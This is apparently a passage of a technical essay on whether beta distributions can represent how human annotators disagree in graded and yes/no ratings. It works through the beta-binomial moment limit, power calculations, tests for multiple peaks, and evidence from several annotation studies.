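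No calculation fails when a beta distribution describes yes-probabilities, because nobody observes those probabilities. But some people in the population might never call any comment offensive, and a beta cannot place a positive share of people at exactly 0. It can only concentrate them near 0, with a small value of alpha. With a handful of answers per person, the difference is negligible, because someone with a yes-probability of 0.01 will also nearly always say no.

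### Ratings heaped on the midpoint

Ratings can also pile up in the middle of the scale. Taverne and Lambert report that one level of a rating scale is often inflated, typically the midpoint or one of the ends. They suspect that some of the people who choose that level always pick it without hesitation, while others might as easily have chosen a neighbouring one. Their example is the left-right political scale in the 2012 European Social Survey, where Belgian respondents' answers pile up at the centre.

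Suppose 30% of annotators always choose the midpoint of a five-point scale from 0 to 4, and the other 70% spread evenly over all five ratings. Then 44% of the ratings are a 2, and each of the other ratings gets 14%. After dividing the ratings by four, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.0875, just above the uniform distribution's 1/12. The beta distribution with the same mean and variance has alpha = beta = 0.93, which makes it a very shallow U with its lowest point at 0.5, the rating that 44% of annotators gave.

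Slicing the interval improves the fit considerably here. The best-fitting beta is then a hump with both parameters near 1.8, and it gives the middle rating about 28%, still well short of 44%. A narrower curve would raise the middle further, but it would lower the probability of ratings of 0 and 4, which the data also contain. A beta can't combine a sharp spike in the centre with a broad spread around it, so the fit is a compromise between the two.

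Responses can heap at particular points even on a continuous slider. *Extending Evidence Accumulation Models to Bounded Continuous Self-report Data* (2026) tested models of how people settle on a slider position. The models failed to reproduce the clusters that arose when a small but non-trivial subset of participants anchored on labelled points such as "neutral". They also made systematic errors near the ends of the scale. The paper suggests removing some of the labels in future experiments, which would be an easy remedy if the labels cause the heaping. The heaping would probably remain if it comes from people who really are neutral, or who have no opinion and want to move on.

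### Which polarisation a beta can show

The standard defence of the beta distribution is that it is flexible. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) calls it "highly flexible" and mentions uniform, single-peaked and U-shaped curves. The beta can take all of these shapes, and the U shape matters for annotator preferences. If half the annotators find a response excellent and the other half find it useless, a beta with two small parameters describes them well. The two groups can also differ in size. With alpha = 0.3 and beta = 0.7, the mean is 0.3 and most of the population lies near 0, with a smaller concentration near 1.

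The defence fails when people disagree from moderate positions. If half the annotators think answer A is slightly better and half think B is slightly better, their preferences lie on either side of the centre, well away from the ends. A beta with a hump would misrepresent them as undecided, and a U-shaped one would misrepresent them as holding extreme views. The defence also fails when one camp is extreme and the other is moderate, as in the third population. So the beta family, even with its U shapes, can represent two opposing camps only when both are at the ends of the scale.

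Some rating scales seem likely to produce shapes that a beta cannot take. *Introducing the Choice-Confidence (CHOCO) Model for Bimodal Data from Subjective Ratings* deals with scales whose two ends are separate choices, such as "real" and "AI-generated" for a picture of a face. A person first picks a side, and the distance from the centre may then reflect confidence. According to SubjectiveScalesModels.jl's *Choice-Confidence (Choco) Model*, the documentation of a software package, an ordinary beta instead assumes that people report a continuous degree of one thing, such as agreement. If people choose sides and are only moderately confident, the peaks will fall between the centre and the ends. A worked example in the online guide *subjective ratings* plots the predictions of several models against ratings with two peaks, and the usual beta-type models miss the peaks. This comparison was made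 by eye on one dataset, so it shows that the failure can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

The image-quality paper, by contrast, has evidence that supports the beta. Its participants switched between an original image and a compressed copy, and rated the damage from 0 to 100. The researchers fitted a beta to the scores for each image, and 93% of the fits passed a chi-square test, which compares the number of scores in each part of the scale with the number the curve predicts. If every population were exactly a beta, about 95% would pass at the 5% level they used, so 93% is close to a perfect result.

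That result is only weak evidence, though. The researchers collected 45 ratings for each question, but they discarded 104 of the 179 completed batches for poor answers to trap questions and another 12 as outliers. That leaves about 16 ratings per question, too few for a chi-square test to detect much. Before any curve was fitted, the outlier rule also removed batches whose scores correlated weakly with the average, which may have excluded a minority who saw the images differently as well as careless raters.

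The same paper also reads too much into the parameters when it concludes that raters were inconsistent at medium levels of distortion because alpha and beta were roughly equal there. Alpha equals beta whenever the mean is 0.5, however closely raters agree, and a mean near 0.5 is what one would expect for medium distortion. The sum of the parameters reflects disagreement, as the paper itself explains.

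Pinitas and Maglogiannis's test can't detect whether a beta has the wrong shape, though they take its results as a sign that the beta is a reasonable approximation. They measured the distance between their program's predicted distributions and the annotators' distributions, with 0 as a perfect match. For arousal predicted from audio on RECOLA, the distance was about 0.6, against more than 13 when the comparison was with a flat distribution. However, the annotators' distributions were themselves betas, fitted to the mean and variance of the ratings, so the test measures only how well the program predicts a mean and a standard deviation. If the six raters of a RECOLA clip had split into two moderate camps, the fitted beta would still have had one hump, and a program that predicted the same hump would have scored perfectly.

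Some researchers rule out even U-shaped betas. In *Belief Bias Identification* (2024), participants described their beliefs by moving two sliders, one for the mean of a beta and one for its standard deviation. The interface didn't allow curves with two peaks, because the graphs had to be easy to interpret, and the paper notes that standard methods of fitting betas to reported beliefs impose the same restriction. At a mean of 0.5, this restriction caps the variance at 1/12, a third of the maximum possible on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone thinks the answer is almost certainly near 0 or near 1 but has no idea which, the closest belief they can report is a uniform distribution.

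## How much data it takes to show that a beta is wrong

A beta distribution can have the wrong shape for a population without the data ever showing it. With graded ratings, researchers see where each annotator stands on the scale, so they can see a gap between two camps once enough people have rated an item. With yes/no answers, they can't directly observe the probability that an annotator says yes or that an item gets a yes. The number of answers per annotator or per item limits what they can learn about these probabilities, even with millions of annotators or items.

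### The beta-binomial model

Call anything that has its own yes-probability a unit. If one person judges $K$ similar comments, the unit is the annotator. If $K$ people judge one comment, the unit is the item. In the beta-binomial model, the yes-probability $x$ varies across units according to a beta distribution, and each of a unit's $K$ answers is independently a yes with probability $x$. The chance of exactly $k$ yes answers is then

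$$P(k)=\binom{K}{k}\frac{B(\alpha+k,\;\beta+K-k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B(a,b)$ is the area under $x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}$ between 0 and 1.

Much of the early work on this model concerned school and aptitude tests, with examinees in place of annotators and right answers in place of yeses. Keats and Lord (1962), in *A Theoretical Distribution for Mental Test Scores*, derived the model from two main assumptions. The first is that a person's answers are independent and each has the same chance of being right, which holds exactly if all questions are equally hard for people of the same ability. The second is that people's expected ability rises linearly with their score. For annotators, the first assumption requires the comments to be about equally borderline, which is often doubtful.

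Keats and Lord fitted the model to six sets of scores, using only the mean and standard deviation. A chi-square test clearly rejected two of the fits. One of those sets had 388,071 examinees, and the other came from an experimental test designed to produce an odd distribution. Keats and Lord thought the fits surprisingly good, given that they had used no measure of skewness. Lord (1964), in *True-Score Theory*, then let the two ends of the beta vary as well, giving it four parameters. This version passed a chi-square test on most sets of scores, but not on those with more than 100,000 examinees. With that many people, the chi-square test can detect trivial errors, so these rejections show only that the beta is not exactly right.

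The good fits are also weaker evidence than they look, because very different distributions of ability can produce the same scores.

### Why K answers reveal only K moments

Let $f$ be any mixing distribution, beta or not, and let $m_r$ be its $r$-th moment, the average of $x^r$. The chance of $k$ yes answers from a unit is

$$P(k)=\binom{K}{k}\int_0^1 x^k(1-x)^{K-k}f(x)\,dx
=\binom{K}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{K-k}(-1)^j\binom{K-k}{j}\,m_{k+j}.$$

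The second expression comes from multiplying out $(1-x)^{K-k}$. No power of $x$ in it exceeds $K$, so the probabilities depend only on $m_1,\dots,m_K$. If two mixing distributions have the same first $K$ moments, they give every possible dataset the same probability, so adding more units won't tell them apart.

We can estimate those $K$ moments from the data. Any $r$ of a unit's $K$ answers are all yes with probability $x^r$, so the share of such selections that are all yes is an unbiased estimate of $x^r$. Averaging this share over all units estimates $m_r$. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, use this estimator and also prove the limit. The limit was known much earlier. Lord (1967), in *Estimating True-Score Distributions in Psychological Testing (An Empirical Bayes Estimation Problem)*, points out that even an infinite number of examinees would not determine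 the distribution of ability, and credits the moment formula to a 1948 paper by Skellam.

Keats and Lord had a reasonable defence of the beta. If the scores fit a beta-binomial exactly, any other distribution of ability that fits them must have a number of turning points or points of inflection at least of the order of the number of questions, and they thought such distributions unlikely in practice. A related fact is that two densities with the same first $K$ moments must cross at least $K+1$ times. (With fewer crossings, some polynomial of degree $K$ or less would be positive wherever the first density is higher and negative wherever it is lower. Its average would then differ between the two, although equal moments make the averages equal.)

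This defence works for long tests but not for small panels of annotators. On a test with 50 questions, the two curves would have to cross 51 times, so the rival curve would need an implausible number of peaks and dips. With three answers per unit, they need to cross only four times, as happens when a curve with two narrow peaks is laid over one with a single broad peak.

### Two, three and four answers per unit

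Suppose every unit gives two answers. Let $p_1$ be the share of units with one yes and $p_2$ the share with two. The first moment is $p_1/2+p_2$ and the second is $p_2$, so the variance of the mixing distribution is

$$\sigma^2=p_2-\left(\frac{p_1}{2}+p_2\right)^2.$$

When this is positive, the counts are overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than they would if every unit had the same yes-probability. The second moment is also below the mean if some units have one yes and one no. The variance is then between zero and $\mu(1-\mu)$, so moment matching always gives a valid beta. This beta exactly reproduces the shares of units with no, one and two yes answers.

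If the estimated variance is negative, no mixing distribution fits, whether beta or not. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) note in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* that with a limited sample, the observed shares very often fall outside the range that any mixing distribution could produce. In the two boundary cases, either all units share one probability or each unit always repeats its own answer, and a beta can come arbitrarily close to both. Two answers per unit can therefore never be evidence against the beta in particular.

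Three answers per unit can show that a beta is wrong if the population is lopsided. In the earlier example, 80% of people sit at 0.5 and 20% at 1, values now read as probabilities of answering yes. The matched beta is Beta(3, 2), which has the same mean (0.6) and second moment (0.4). The third moment, which is the chance that all three answers are yes, is 0.300 for the population and 0.286 for the beta. By the method explained below, a researcher would need about 520 units to detect this difference.

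The two-group population, half at 0.25 and half at 0.75, is harder to distinguish from a beta. It and its matched Beta(1.5, 1.5) are both symmetric, so their third moments are equal.

| Moment | Two groups | Beta(1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| Second | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| Third | 0.21875 | 0.21875 |
| Fourth | 0.1602 | 0.1641 |

With one, two or three answers per unit, no amount of data can distinguish the two groups from the beta. They first differ at four answers, where the chance of four yeses is 16.0% for the two groups and 16.4% for the beta.

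### How many units the test needs

The two populations differ more in the probabilities of the other counts than in the probability of four yeses. Both populations are symmetric, so we can pool counts of 0 with counts of 4, and counts of 1 with counts of 3.

| Yes answers out of four | Two groups | Beta(1.5, 1.5) | Squared gap ÷ beta share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 32.03% | 32.81% | 0.00019 |
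| 1 or 3 | 46.88% | 43.75% | 0.00223 |
| 2 | 21.09% | 23.44% | 0.00234 |

The last column adds up to 0.00476, which is how much each unit contributes, on average, to a chi-square test of the beta. There are three groups of counts. Subtracting one because the shares add up to 100%, and one for the fitted parameter (alpha and beta are equal by symmetry), leaves one degree of freedom. To have an 80% chance of rejecting the beta at the 5% level, the total across units has to reach about (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.85, which takes roughly 1,650 units (7.85 / 0.00476). Choosing the best-fitting beta instead of the moment-matched one changes this by only a few units.

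This calculation is favourable because it assumes the researcher knows the population is symmetric. Without that assumption, the test has two degrees of freedom and needs about 2,000 units. A researcher who looked only at the share of units with four yeses would need about 70,000 units.

The number of units needed to show that a beta is wrong depends heavily on the distance between the camps. With four answers per unit, fewer than 200 units are enough if the camps sit at 0.1 and 0.9, but the test needs more than 900,000 if they sit at 0.4 and 0.6, where the matched curve is Beta(12, 12). Mistaking two camps for a single hump probably does the least harm when they are close together, which is also when they are hardest to detect.

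Collecting more answers per unit helps much more than adding units. With ten answers per unit, about 90 units would be enough to reject the best-fitting symmetric beta for camps at 0.25 and 0.75. That is 900 answers in total, compared with 6,600 at four answers per unit. A project with a fixed budget should therefore collect many answers on a few items if its goal is to learn the shape of the mixing distribution. Most preference datasets instead have few answers on each of many items.

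### What very large samples leave open

Rejecting a single beta is easier than finding the right shape for the distribution. Lord simulated 1,000 examinees with abilities drawn from a Beta(3, 3), each answering 24 questions. He did this eight times and estimated the distribution of ability from each sample without assuming a beta. All eight estimates fitted their data well but differed substantially from one another.

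He then moved to real tests of 20 to 50 questions, with about 20,000 pupils in each sample. For one test, a bell-shaped curve and a curve with an extra bump both fitted the first sample. The curve with the bump fitted the second sample poorly, with a misfit that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Lord still considered 20,000 cases too few for firm conclusions about the detailed shape. He also thought the choice between the curves might matter little in practice, because both predicted similar test scores.

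Tian and colleagues measure error by the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance people must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. They show that, however many units the researcher has, every estimation method has an expected error above $1/(4K)$ for some population, where $K$ is the number of answers per unit. With five answers per unit, that bound is 0.05, or a twentieth of the scale. The two-group population and Beta(1.5, 1.5) are 0.118 apart. With three answers per unit, both produce the same distribution of data, so any method must be off by at least 0.059 on average for one of them. Vinayak and colleagues show that maximum likelihood without a fixed family of curves achieves an error proportional to $1/K$ when there are enough units, but they note that many different distributions can tie for the best fit.

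These are worst cases, and sometimes a few moments are enough to determine the distribution's shape. Tian and colleagues used Norwegian Kennel Club records of about 8,000 dog litters to test whether the probability that a puppy is male varies between litters. From the litters with at least ten puppies, they estimated a mean probability of 0.497 and a second moment of 0.249. The variance is therefore about 0.002, and they could not distinguish the distribution from a single spike at one half, which is the only possible shape if the variance is zero. Annotators who disagree about borderline comments won't have a variance so close to zero, so the shape of their distribution will be harder to determine.

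### Tests for several peaks in graded ratings

Graded ratings remove the problem of hidden probabilities, and statisticians have tests for whether a sample comes from a distribution with more than one peak. Silverman's test starts by placing a small bell curve on each rating and adding the curves together. The width of the bell curves is called the bandwidth. A narrow bandwidth gives a total with many peaks, and a wide one gives a single peak. *Bump hunting with non-Gaussian kernels* explains that the bell curves should be normal curves because the number of peaks then never rises as the bandwidth grows. Every sample therefore has one critical bandwidth, the smallest that leaves a single peak.

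For the two-group population, the critical bandwidth is exactly 0.25, half the distance between the groups. A large value suggests separate groups, since it takes a lot of blurring to join them. To judge whether the value is too large for a single-peaked population, the researcher draws many new samples of the same size from the blurred, single-peaked curve and finds the critical bandwidth of each. *critband* (2026), which describes a software package for this analysis, defines the p-value as the share of these samples whose critical bandwidth is at least as large as the original.

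The dip test in *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) needs no bandwidth. It measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the ratings, which gives the share of annotators at or below each point, and the closest cumulative distribution with a single peak. To assess significance, the test compares this gap with those found in samples from a flat distribution, which in large samples is the single-peaked case most easily mistaken for several peaks. The R function documented in *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality* (R Documentation) obtains the p-value from a table of gaps for flat samples or by simulation.

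*Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018) reports that Silverman's test has more power than the dip test in moderate to large samples, but that without an adjustment it can be conservative and miss real peaks. *Multimode* (2018) describes Hall and York's correction to Silverman's test, for scales with fixed ends or for peaks within a chosen interval. *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (2016) compared methods on simulated samples from 25 known distributions and found that none was always best. With samples of 50, Hall and York's version had the lowest power on four of the two-peaked distributions, but it was the only method that clearly detected the small second peak of another distribution. Those samples of 50 were the smallest in the study, and they are ten times the size of the usual annotator panel.

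Both tests check for a single peak, not whether a beta fits. A U-shaped beta has a peak at each end of the scale, so a sample from it may well fail. Finding several peaks therefore rules out a beta only if at least one of them lies in the interior. A population can also pass when no beta fits it, for example if its longer tail runs toward the end of the scale nearer its peak.

Scales with few levels cause another problem, because both tests were designed for continuous data. Suppose that 20% of annotators choose each of five ratings. The cumulative distribution then jumps by 0.2 at every level, and a smooth curve must be at least 0.1 away from one side of each jump. With a hundred ratings, a gap of 0.1 is enough for the dip test to reject a single peak, even though the ratings are evenly spread.

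A chi-square test avoids this. The researcher cuts a beta into five equal slices, as Taverne and Lambert do, and compares the probability in each slice with the observed share. If the true shares are 10%, 35%, 10%, 35% and 10%, about 40 annotators on one item would give an 80% chance of rejecting the best-fitting beta. A small study could collect that many annotations, but most datasets have far fewer per item.

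### Five annotators per item

In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) studied ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic language. They say that the usual statistics for detecting two peaks become unstable and lack power with around five annotators per item, which is why they devised their own index of opposition. They didn't test this claim, but a small calculation can check it.

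Suppose five annotators rate a response from 0 to 4, and a panel counts as split if nobody chooses the midpoint and at least two people fall on each side. If opinion follows the sliced Beta(1.5, 1.5), 25.3% of people choose the midpoint. The chance that none of the five does so is 0.747⁵, or 0.233, and the chance of a three-to-two division between the sides is then 0.625. About 15% of panels will therefore look split even though the population has a single hump. If the population instead has the two camps from the previous example, with 10% at the midpoint, about 37% of panels will look split (0.9⁵ × 0.625).

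A split panel is therefore only about two and a half times as likely when people form two camps as when their preferences follow a single hump. If one item in ten divides people into camps and the rest follow the hump, 78% of the panels that look split come from items with a single hump. Someone browsing the dataset for polarised items would then mostly find panels that split by chance.

Researchers can learn more from a large collection of items than from any one panel. In the same example, 16.8% of panels would be split overall, compared with 14.5% if no item had camps, and about 2,000 items with five annotators each would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers would then know that some items divide people, but not which ones. The comparison also depends on knowing how often panels split on ordinary items, and an error of two percentage points in that rate would hide the effect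 or create a false one.

### Emotion ratings from six annotators and from three

Pinitas and Maglogiannis worked with panels of this size. RECOLA contains recordings of 23 people solving a problem together remotely, and six expert raters continuously rated the emotion in them. SEWA contains recordings of 398 people from six cultures who watched advertisements and then discussed them by video chat, and three annotators rated these. Both groups rated valence, which is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal, which is how intense it is.

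The researchers cut the recordings into three-second windows starting every 0.4 seconds, which gave 5,268 windows for RECOLA and 8,162 for SEWA. Neighbouring windows share most of their content, so they are far from independent. The researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ratings for each window, and trained small neural networks to predict both from features such as sound and facial movement.

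They scored the predictions with a measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect. The table shows the best result for each quantity across all combinations of features and network.

| Dataset and dimension | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| RECOLA, arousal | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| RECOLA, valence | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| SEWA, arousal | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| SEWA, valence | 0.78 | 0.57 |

These figures help to explain the very low agreement on skewness in RECOLA. The skewness was calculated from the predicted mean and standard deviation, and for arousal the predicted standard deviations were almost unrelated to the real ones, so agreement would have been low even if every panel's ratings had followed a beta exactly. On SEWA, where the mean and standard deviation were easier to predict, the beta's agreement on skewness reached 0.30 for arousal from visual features, against 0.28 for networks trained directly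 on skewness. For valence the figures were 0.23 and 0.25.

Small panels may also explain part of the failure. When six ratings are drawn from a normal distribution, whose true skewness is zero, their sample skewness has a standard deviation of about 0.6. By comparison, a beta with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15 has a skewness of only −0.23. If the targets came from the raw ratings, they were mostly noise, and no family of curves could have predicted them.

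The divergence scores, which compare each predicted beta with another beta fitted to the ratings, are equally weak evidence in the beta's favour. Suppose two of the three SEWA annotators rate a window 0.2 and the third rates it 0.8. The mean is 0.4 and the variance is 0.08, and the beta with that mean and variance is Beta(0.8, 1.2). A network that predicted this beta would get a perfect score of zero, even though the density is highest at 0, which nobody chose, and falls steadily from there to 1. On SEWA, the scores for arousal were roughly 0.8 to 1.1, compared with 2.0 to 2.4 for a flat distribution. The gap shows that the networks had learned something about the mean and variance of the ratings.

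Pinitas and Maglogiannis suggest mixtures or nonparametric distributions as a remedy for the beta's limited shapes. They also say that their method ignores who gave each rating. That information could partly make up for the small panel, because the same six experts rated the RECOLA recordings. Three high ratings and three low ones in a single window could easily be chance, but chance would be a poor explanation if the same three people gave the high ratings in window after window, across many recordings.

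## Graded judgements of meaning: how often annotators split into groups

Panels of three or six people are too small to show whether opinion on a single item has one peak or two. Three studies of how people interpret sentences used much larger panels and examined the shape of the ratings for each item. Two found a second group of annotators on roughly a tenth to a fifth of the items, while the third found no item with a second peak. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies chose different items, used different scales and tested for different things.

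### Second groups among crowdworkers and professionals

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked crowdworkers how likely the second sentence in a pair was to be true, given the first. They sampled 100 pairs from each of five existing datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider that ran from definitely false to definitely true. The centre meant that the second sentence was consistent with the first but not necessarily true. After the researchers removed unreliable raters and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. They rescaled each person's ratings within each batch of 20 pairs to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

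For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, about 29 on average. One was a single normal curve (a Gaussian). The other was a mixture (a weighted sum of normal curves), and the fitting procedure chose the number of curves, which could be one. If people differ only by random error around a shared answer, extra curves shouldn't help predict the ratings set aside.

For most pairs, the two models did equally well. Where they differed, the mixture nearly always predicted better, so the extra curves weren't just overfitting. In 20% of the pairs, the second curve had a weight above 0.2, or about six of the 29 people. Pairs with three substantial curves were rare. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had removed 14 workers because their ratings correlated poorly with other people's, which may have excluded a real minority. They had also removed 37 workers with too few usable ratings,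 but restoring them did not change the overall conclusions.

In *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023) had four professional annotators rate how close 14,951 pairs of Chinese sentences were in meaning, from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). The researchers called a pair contentious if its four ratings had a standard deviation above 0.5, and had 15 more people rate each contentious pair. There were 6,051 such pairs, each with 19 ratings in total.

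Wang and colleagues compared a single normal curve with a mixture of normal curves on 2,000 of these pairs. The mixture fitted better for 83% of them, but only 11.3% had a second curve with a weight of at least 0.2, and three pairs had a third. So for at least seven in ten pairs, the mixture fitted better even though there was no sizeable second group of annotators. They conclude that neither an average nor a single normal curve is adequate when disagreement is high. They still used a single normal curve for every pair, because few pairs had two groups and the second curve's weight was low.

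The way the data were split also makes the 83% hard to interpret. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside some ratings of every pair, so their mixtures had to predict other people's ratings of the same pair. Wang and colleagues instead describe splitting the pairs themselves, with 4,051 for fitting and 2,000 for testing. A mixture fitted to one set of pairs can do well on another just because pairs differ in their average ratings, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they avoided this.

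### What a second normal curve shows

Neither team compared its mixtures with a beta distribution, which can fit ratings well where a normal curve fits them poorly. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of a curve's height at an observed rating, and a better model gives new ratings a higher log-likelihood on average. The table shows how much log-likelihood the best normal curve and the best beta lose per rating, compared with the true distribution.

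| True distribution of the ratings | Loss with a normal curve | Loss with a beta |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(20, 20), a narrow hump | under 0.001 | 0 |
| Flat | 0.18 | 0 |
| Beta(5, 1), rising towards the top of the scale | 0.27 | 0 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), a U | 0.62 | 0 |
| Two equal camps around 0.25 and 0.75, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

With enough ratings, a mixture of normal curves would fit better than a single normal curve in every row, but this would be evidence against a beta only in the last row. When ratings are U-shaped, the mixture places one curve near each end of the scale, each with about half the weight. A researcher who wants to know whether people disagree should count that item as split, but a single beta fully describes it.

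Lopsided ratings with only one peak can also produce a large second curve. Suppose 60% of the weight belongs to a normal curve centred at 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 40% to one centred at 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.12. Their sum has one peak, near 0.9, and a long tail towards 0. About 2% of it lies above the top of the scale. Its skewness is −1.02. The beta with the same mean and variance, Beta(8.1, 1.5), has almost the same skewness, −1.04, even though the second curve has twice the weight that either team required.

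Wang and colleagues illustrate multiple peaks with two pairs of English sentences, each rated by 15 language-technology researchers. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man carrying a canoe with a dog, and the second describes a dog carrying a man in a canoe. The ratings run from 0 to 3.5, and the fitted mixture has three peaks. After dividing the ratings by five, the beta distribution with the same mean and variance is Beta(1.4, 2.9), which has one lopsided hump. At every point on the scale, the share of annotators at or below that point differs from the share this beta predicts by at most 16 percentage points. For the other pair, about someone grating a carrot, the mixture has two peaks, the matched beta is Beta(2.1, 2.3), and the largest gap is 13 points. With 15 ratings, rejecting a curve fitted to the same data requires a gap of roughly 20 points, so neither example rules out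 a single beta.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's results also give the beta some support. About 80% of their pairs had no substantial second curve, and a narrow beta away from the ends of the scale is nearly identical to a normal curve, as the first row of the table shows. The remaining 20% probably include some U-shaped distributions and lopsided humps that a beta could fit. A beta therefore probably fails on fewer than 20% of the pairs, although groups too small to reach the threshold would raise that figure.

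### No second peak in 210 everyday inferences

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked people how likely one event was to result from another, such as crops perishing after a drought. They split 105 items from an older test of common sense, each with a situation and two possible effects, into 210 questions. Between 25 and 30 people (median 28) answered each question on a slider from 0 to 100.

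The researchers then ran Silverman's test, which measures how much smoothing it takes to merge the ratings into one peak. The test did not reject the hypothesis of a single peak for any of the 210 items. They also report that the responses to most items approximate a beta distribution with one peak. But they give no fitted parameters and no test of the fit, and in a figure caption they describe the typical shape as a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. 28 ratings are too few to tell those two curves apart reliably, so their remark describes the general shape of the data and isn't really evidence for the beta formula.

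The absence of rejections is suspicious. At the 5% level that Kamath and colleagues used, an accurate test would wrongly reject about ten of 210 single-peaked items. If the items are independent, the chance of no rejections is about 1 in 50,000. The most likely explanation is that the test was too conservative, as Silverman's test can be without an adjustment.

With no rejections in 210 tests, we can be 95% confident that the test's rejection rate on items like these is below 1.4%. If the test detects nearly every split item, fewer than 1.4% of the items are split. If it detects only one in ten, as many as 14% could be split, which is more than Wang and colleagues found and not far below Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's 20%.

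The true power depends on how tight the camps are and how far apart they are. Twenty-eight ratings are plenty to detect two tight camps that are far apart, so very few of these items can have such camps. Broad camps with overlapping ratings are much harder to detect. In the earlier example, where 35% of annotators chose each of two moderate ratings and the rest spread over the other three, rejecting a beta took about 40 annotators.

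Any hidden groups of annotators are most likely to be found on items with a median rating near the middle. When the median was very high or very low, people mostly agreed. When it was near the middle, their ratings spread out the most, and they did not closely agree on any item that the chance was medium. A single wide beta distribution could produce this spread, but so could two groups with moderate ratings.

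Kamath and colleagues also checked whether the responses were reproducible. Thirty new participants rated a sample of 30 items, and another 30 rated the same items with slightly different wording. The average ratings barely changed, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.97. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, found no significant differences. But with about 30 ratings on each side, that gap has to reach about 36 percentage points to be significant. Annotators split evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 would never be more than 30 points away from the matched beta, Beta(1.5, 1.5), so the test could easily miss even that difference. The results are therefore much weaker evidence about the shape of the distributions than about the averages, which are clearly reproducible.

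### Peaks that come from pooling items

When Kamath and colleagues combined the ratings of all 210 items, they got three clear peaks, at very low, balanced and very high likelihood. This is consistent with the finding of one peak per item. Ratings for very likely and very unlikely effects gather in different places, so the combined ratings can have several peaks even if each item has only one.

For example, suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of unlikely, balanced and likely items, whose ratings follow Beta(2, 14), Beta(8, 8) and Beta(14, 2) respectively. Each distribution has a single peak, at 0.07, 0.5 and 0.93. The pooled ratings have all three peaks, and between neighbouring peaks the density falls to about half the height of the central one.

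The pooled ratings have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.103, so the beta with the same mean and variance has alpha = beta = 0.71. This beta is U-shaped, with its lowest point at 0.5, where the pooled ratings have a peak. A researcher who fitted one beta to the pooled ratings would rightly reject it, even though every item follows a beta perfectly. The poor fit wouldn't show that annotators disagree in a way a beta can't represent, because the three peaks come entirely from differences between items.

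Kamath and colleagues also plotted the pooled ratings from Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study, which have three peaks as well, with hardly any ratings in between. They conclude from this that their own items produce more graded judgements, which seems right. But the plot can't show how often annotators split, because the same three peaks would appear if everyone agreed on every pair and the pairs came in three kinds. The only evidence for a split in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study comes from the separate fits to each pair.

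### Ambiguous wording and contentious items

Some of the groups that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found seem to come from words that people understand differently. Raters disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and about whether "confess that" implies that what the person confessed is true.

*Two competing hypotheses* sets out linguists' two explanations for the intermediate average ratings of such verbs. On one view, a reader either takes "discover" to presuppose that the discovery is true or doesn't, and the average depends on how often people choose each reading, as with an ambiguous word. On the other view, there are no separate readings, and the verb supports the inference to a degree. In *Factivity, presupposition projection, and the role of discrete knowledge*, Grove and White turned both views into statistical models and fitted them to existing ratings.

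These views predict different distributions of ratings. If each person settles on one reading, the ratings should form a mixture with one group per reading, which a single beta often can't represent. If the verb supports the inference by degrees, a distribution with one peak might be enough to describe them. But ambiguity doesn't guarantee two groups, because a person who notices both readings might set the slider somewhere between them. If most people did so, the ratings would have a single peak in the middle.

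Raters disagreed more when they saw more context, though one might expect context to settle which meaning is intended. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested the effect of context with new pairs, made by replacing one word in a sentence from Wikipedia. Some raters saw only the original word and its replacement, others saw both sentences, and others saw the whole original paragraph and the altered sentence. The average variance of the rescaled ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The mixture's advantage over a single normal curve, measured in log-likelihood, rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs.

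In one of these pairs, "boating" became "picnicking". Most people who saw only the two words put the slider near the centre, since someone who is boating may or may not be picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group of raters moved towards "definitely false", and a smaller group stayed near the centre. A single beta distribution cannot have one peak near an end of the scale and another in the middle.

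Long paragraphs are also tiring to read, which could increase disagreement by itself. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski acknowledge this, but argue that random errors would widen the distribution without giving it several peaks. That is true of errors that scatter evenly around the right answer, but people who lose patience might leave the slider near the centre, which would create a separate peak. The mixture's advantages of 0.21 and 0.22 are also fairly small. If they are averages per rating, they are close to the 0.18 that flat ratings would produce, and a single beta can fit flat ratings exactly.

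The choice of items matters at least as much as the wording. To find difficult pairs, Wang and colleagues chose sentences from TED talks where two automatic measures of similarity gave very different results, inference pairs on which five earlier annotators had not all agreed, and pairs that shared many words but differed in meaning. They then tested only the pairs that their first four annotators disagreed about. Their 11.3% is therefore a share of the most contentious pairs in a collection chosen for its difficulty.

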